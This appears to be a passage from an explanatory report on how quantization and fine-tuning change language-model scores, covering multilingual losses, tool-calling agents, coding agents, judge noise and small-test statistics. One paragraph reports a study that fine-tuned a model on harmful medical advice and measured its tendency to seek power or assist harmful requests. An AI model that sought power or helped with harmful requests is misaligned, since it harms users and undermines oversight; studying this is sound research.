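The default benchmarks are in English, so they can't establish how much a particular model loses in other languages, where the loss can be larger. On long inputs, the 4-bit methods lowered scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points in English, while NF4 lowered them by 14 points in other widely used languages. Languages in non-Latin scripts did not consistently lose more. Earlier studies disagree about the effect of language. Marchisio and colleagues found in 2024 that compression did the most harm in non-Latin scripts and that human raters saw more damage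 than automatic scores showed. Kaplan cites a later study of a 70B model that found no significant effect of language, and suggests that larger models tolerate compression better.

Some of these losses are changes in behavior rather than in knowledge. When asked to write biographies, the original Llama-3.1-70B gave no checkable facts in 29% of its replies, and its NF4 copy gave none in 52%. Each of these replies scored zero.

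### Models that work with tools

An agent is a model that calls software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, August 2026) compared several sizes of a current open-weight model. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that the model must complete at a command line, IFBench tests instruction-following, and GPQA Diamond is the hard science test described earlier.

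| Version | Size | GPQA Diamond | IFBench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 55 GB | Matches the developer's figure | Matches the developer's figure | Matches the developer's figure |
| 4-bit | 17 GB | Little difference | No change | Matches the 16-bit score |
| 2-bit | 10.7 GB | Slightly lower | No change | Noticeably lower |
| 1-bit | 6.2 GB | About the level of guessing | Useless | Useless |

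The short tests predicted the agent result for the 4-bit copy. For the 2-bit copy, IFBench showed no sign of the decline in the agent result, and GPQA Diamond showed only a weak one. The 2-bit copy also wrote about a quarter more text on tasks that both versions solved.

With 89 tasks, though, "matches" is a weak claim. Even if only 10% of the outcomes changed, the standard error would be 3.4 points, so a true loss of five points could easily go unnoticed.

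Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, found a sharper contrast in older models. Four-bit compression reduced performance by 1 to 3% on tool use and planning but by 10 to 15% on simulated applications, such as text games and science experiments. Those simulations have only 20 to 90 cases each, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Compression also reduced performance more when models had to write tool calls in JSON, a strict format that software reads, than when they could use plain text.

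An agent's final score can stay flat even when it makes many more mistakes. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested customer-service agents on τ²-bench, where another model plays the customer. The agent may make up to ten failed tool calls before the conversation ends. These are the results for Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, on telephone-support tasks:

| | 16-bit | 4-bit |
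|---|---|---|
| Final score | 66.7% | 65.4% |
| Share of calls to tools the agent doesn't have | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Failed calls per conversation | 1.45 | 3.64 |
| Conversations that hit the limit, out of 456 | 5 | 46 |
| Success after at least one failed call | 55% | 55% |

Almost all the mistaken calls were to tools that only the customer could use, such as the airplane mode switch, and the original model had already tried nearly all of them. Jang and colleagues attribute these mistakes to near-ties between a right and a wrong action, much as Dutta and colleagues explain flips.

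The compressed agent usually had enough attempts left to recover. To estimate the effect of a stricter limit, Jang and colleagues rescored the logs, counting a conversation as failed once it passed a lower number of failures. The gap in final score grew from 1.3 points with ten permitted failures to 7.5 with five and 16.7 with two. A new run under the lower limit would be stronger evidence. The flat score accurately summarizes how many customers get help from a service that allows ten attempts, but it is not an accurate summary for an agent whose first wrong action might delete a file.

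Jang and colleagues tested ten pairings of a model with a type of task, and tool errors rose significantly in only two. In the second, Qwen-3.5-27B on telephone support, they rose only from 0.3% to 1.2%. For Gemma, showing the agent its list of tools again after each failed call raised the 4-bit agent's score to 71.3%, above the 66.7% that the original model scored without this help.

Compression can also change how a programming agent works. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four models three attempts at each of 115 competition problems and let them run and revise their code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B succeeded in 27 of its 345 attempts, 17 of them without running any code. Its 4-bit AWQ copy succeeded in 25 and ran code in all 25.

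Mehboob and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy for any of the four, but the baselines were too low for this to show equivalence. The 32B model went from 48 solved attempts to 37 with AWQ and 38 with GPTQ, a loss of more than a fifth in each case. The AWQ loss was significant before correction for multiple tests, but not after.

### Retrained models as agents

Fine-tuning can make benchmark ability and agent ability diverge more than compression does. Dong and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning. The retrained model was better at traditional reasoning tasks, but its tool-use accuracy was 43.6%, compared with 70% for Qwen2.5-7B, and its progress in a set of planning games was 1%, compared with 33%. DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in mathematics, so this isn't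 a clean before-and-after comparison. It does show that a high mathematics score doesn't predict whether a retrained model can still use tools.

Whether the model reasons before answering can also change the result. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying how much of it was harmful, and then measured their tendency to seek power or help with harmful requests. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. The study measured conduct, not ability, but it is a reason to test a retrained model in the mode people will use.

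### Judges and small agent tests against the default suite

Kaplan argues that a constant bias in a judge model cancels when the same judge rates a model before and after a change, unless the change affects something the judge assesses poorly. A modification that alters style is the obvious risk. In the output-quality study, the judge gave the same text the same rating 86% of the time and accounted for only 8% of the variance in Qwen's scores. Most of the rest came from differences between Qwen's replies, so adding prompts would reduce the noise more than improving the judge.

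An average rating can also hide rare failures. If 5% of replies fell from 7 to 1 and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by 0.3 points, which is Kaplan's margin. Someone who couldn't accept one unusable reply in twenty would need a smaller margin or a separate count of very low ratings.

Small agent tests are even easier to get wrong. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three models on 67 tasks with requests in Polish and tool names in English. In the first run, performance seemed to collapse between 4 and 3 bits, but the scoring had rejected correct calculations because the model rounded an intermediate result. After Prejzner fixed this, the collapse came between 3 and 2 bits in all three models, and the strongest model's score fell from 72% to 4%. That model scored lower at 4 bits (54%) than at 3 bits, but the difference was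 no longer significant once Prejzner removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for multiple tests.

*Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared how 8-bit and 4-bit agents recovered from tool failures on just 20 order-management tasks. Neither precision was consistently better. The measured effect varied with the model, the prompt and the scoring policy, including whether the policy counted tasks that an agent couldn't complete even when every tool worked.

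The default suite is much better at measuring small changes. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, enough to detect a one-point loss, which a test of 89 tasks can't do. It also runs without a judge or a simulated customer. Migdał's comparison cost around $3,000 in computing. He left out the 8-bit agent run by accident, then decided that adding it would be costly and unnecessary. A small test of the intended work is still worth running because it can catch a large failure that the default suite doesn't test for, such as a 4-bit model losing the ability to find a fact in a long document.

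An agent's logs can make such a test more informative without extra runs. Jang and colleagues' 456 conversations with the original Gemma model produced only 456 final results but about 3,300 tool calls. Even with intervals calculated by resampling whole tasks, tool errors clearly rose, by 14 to 24 points, while the change in the final score was too small to distinguish from noise.
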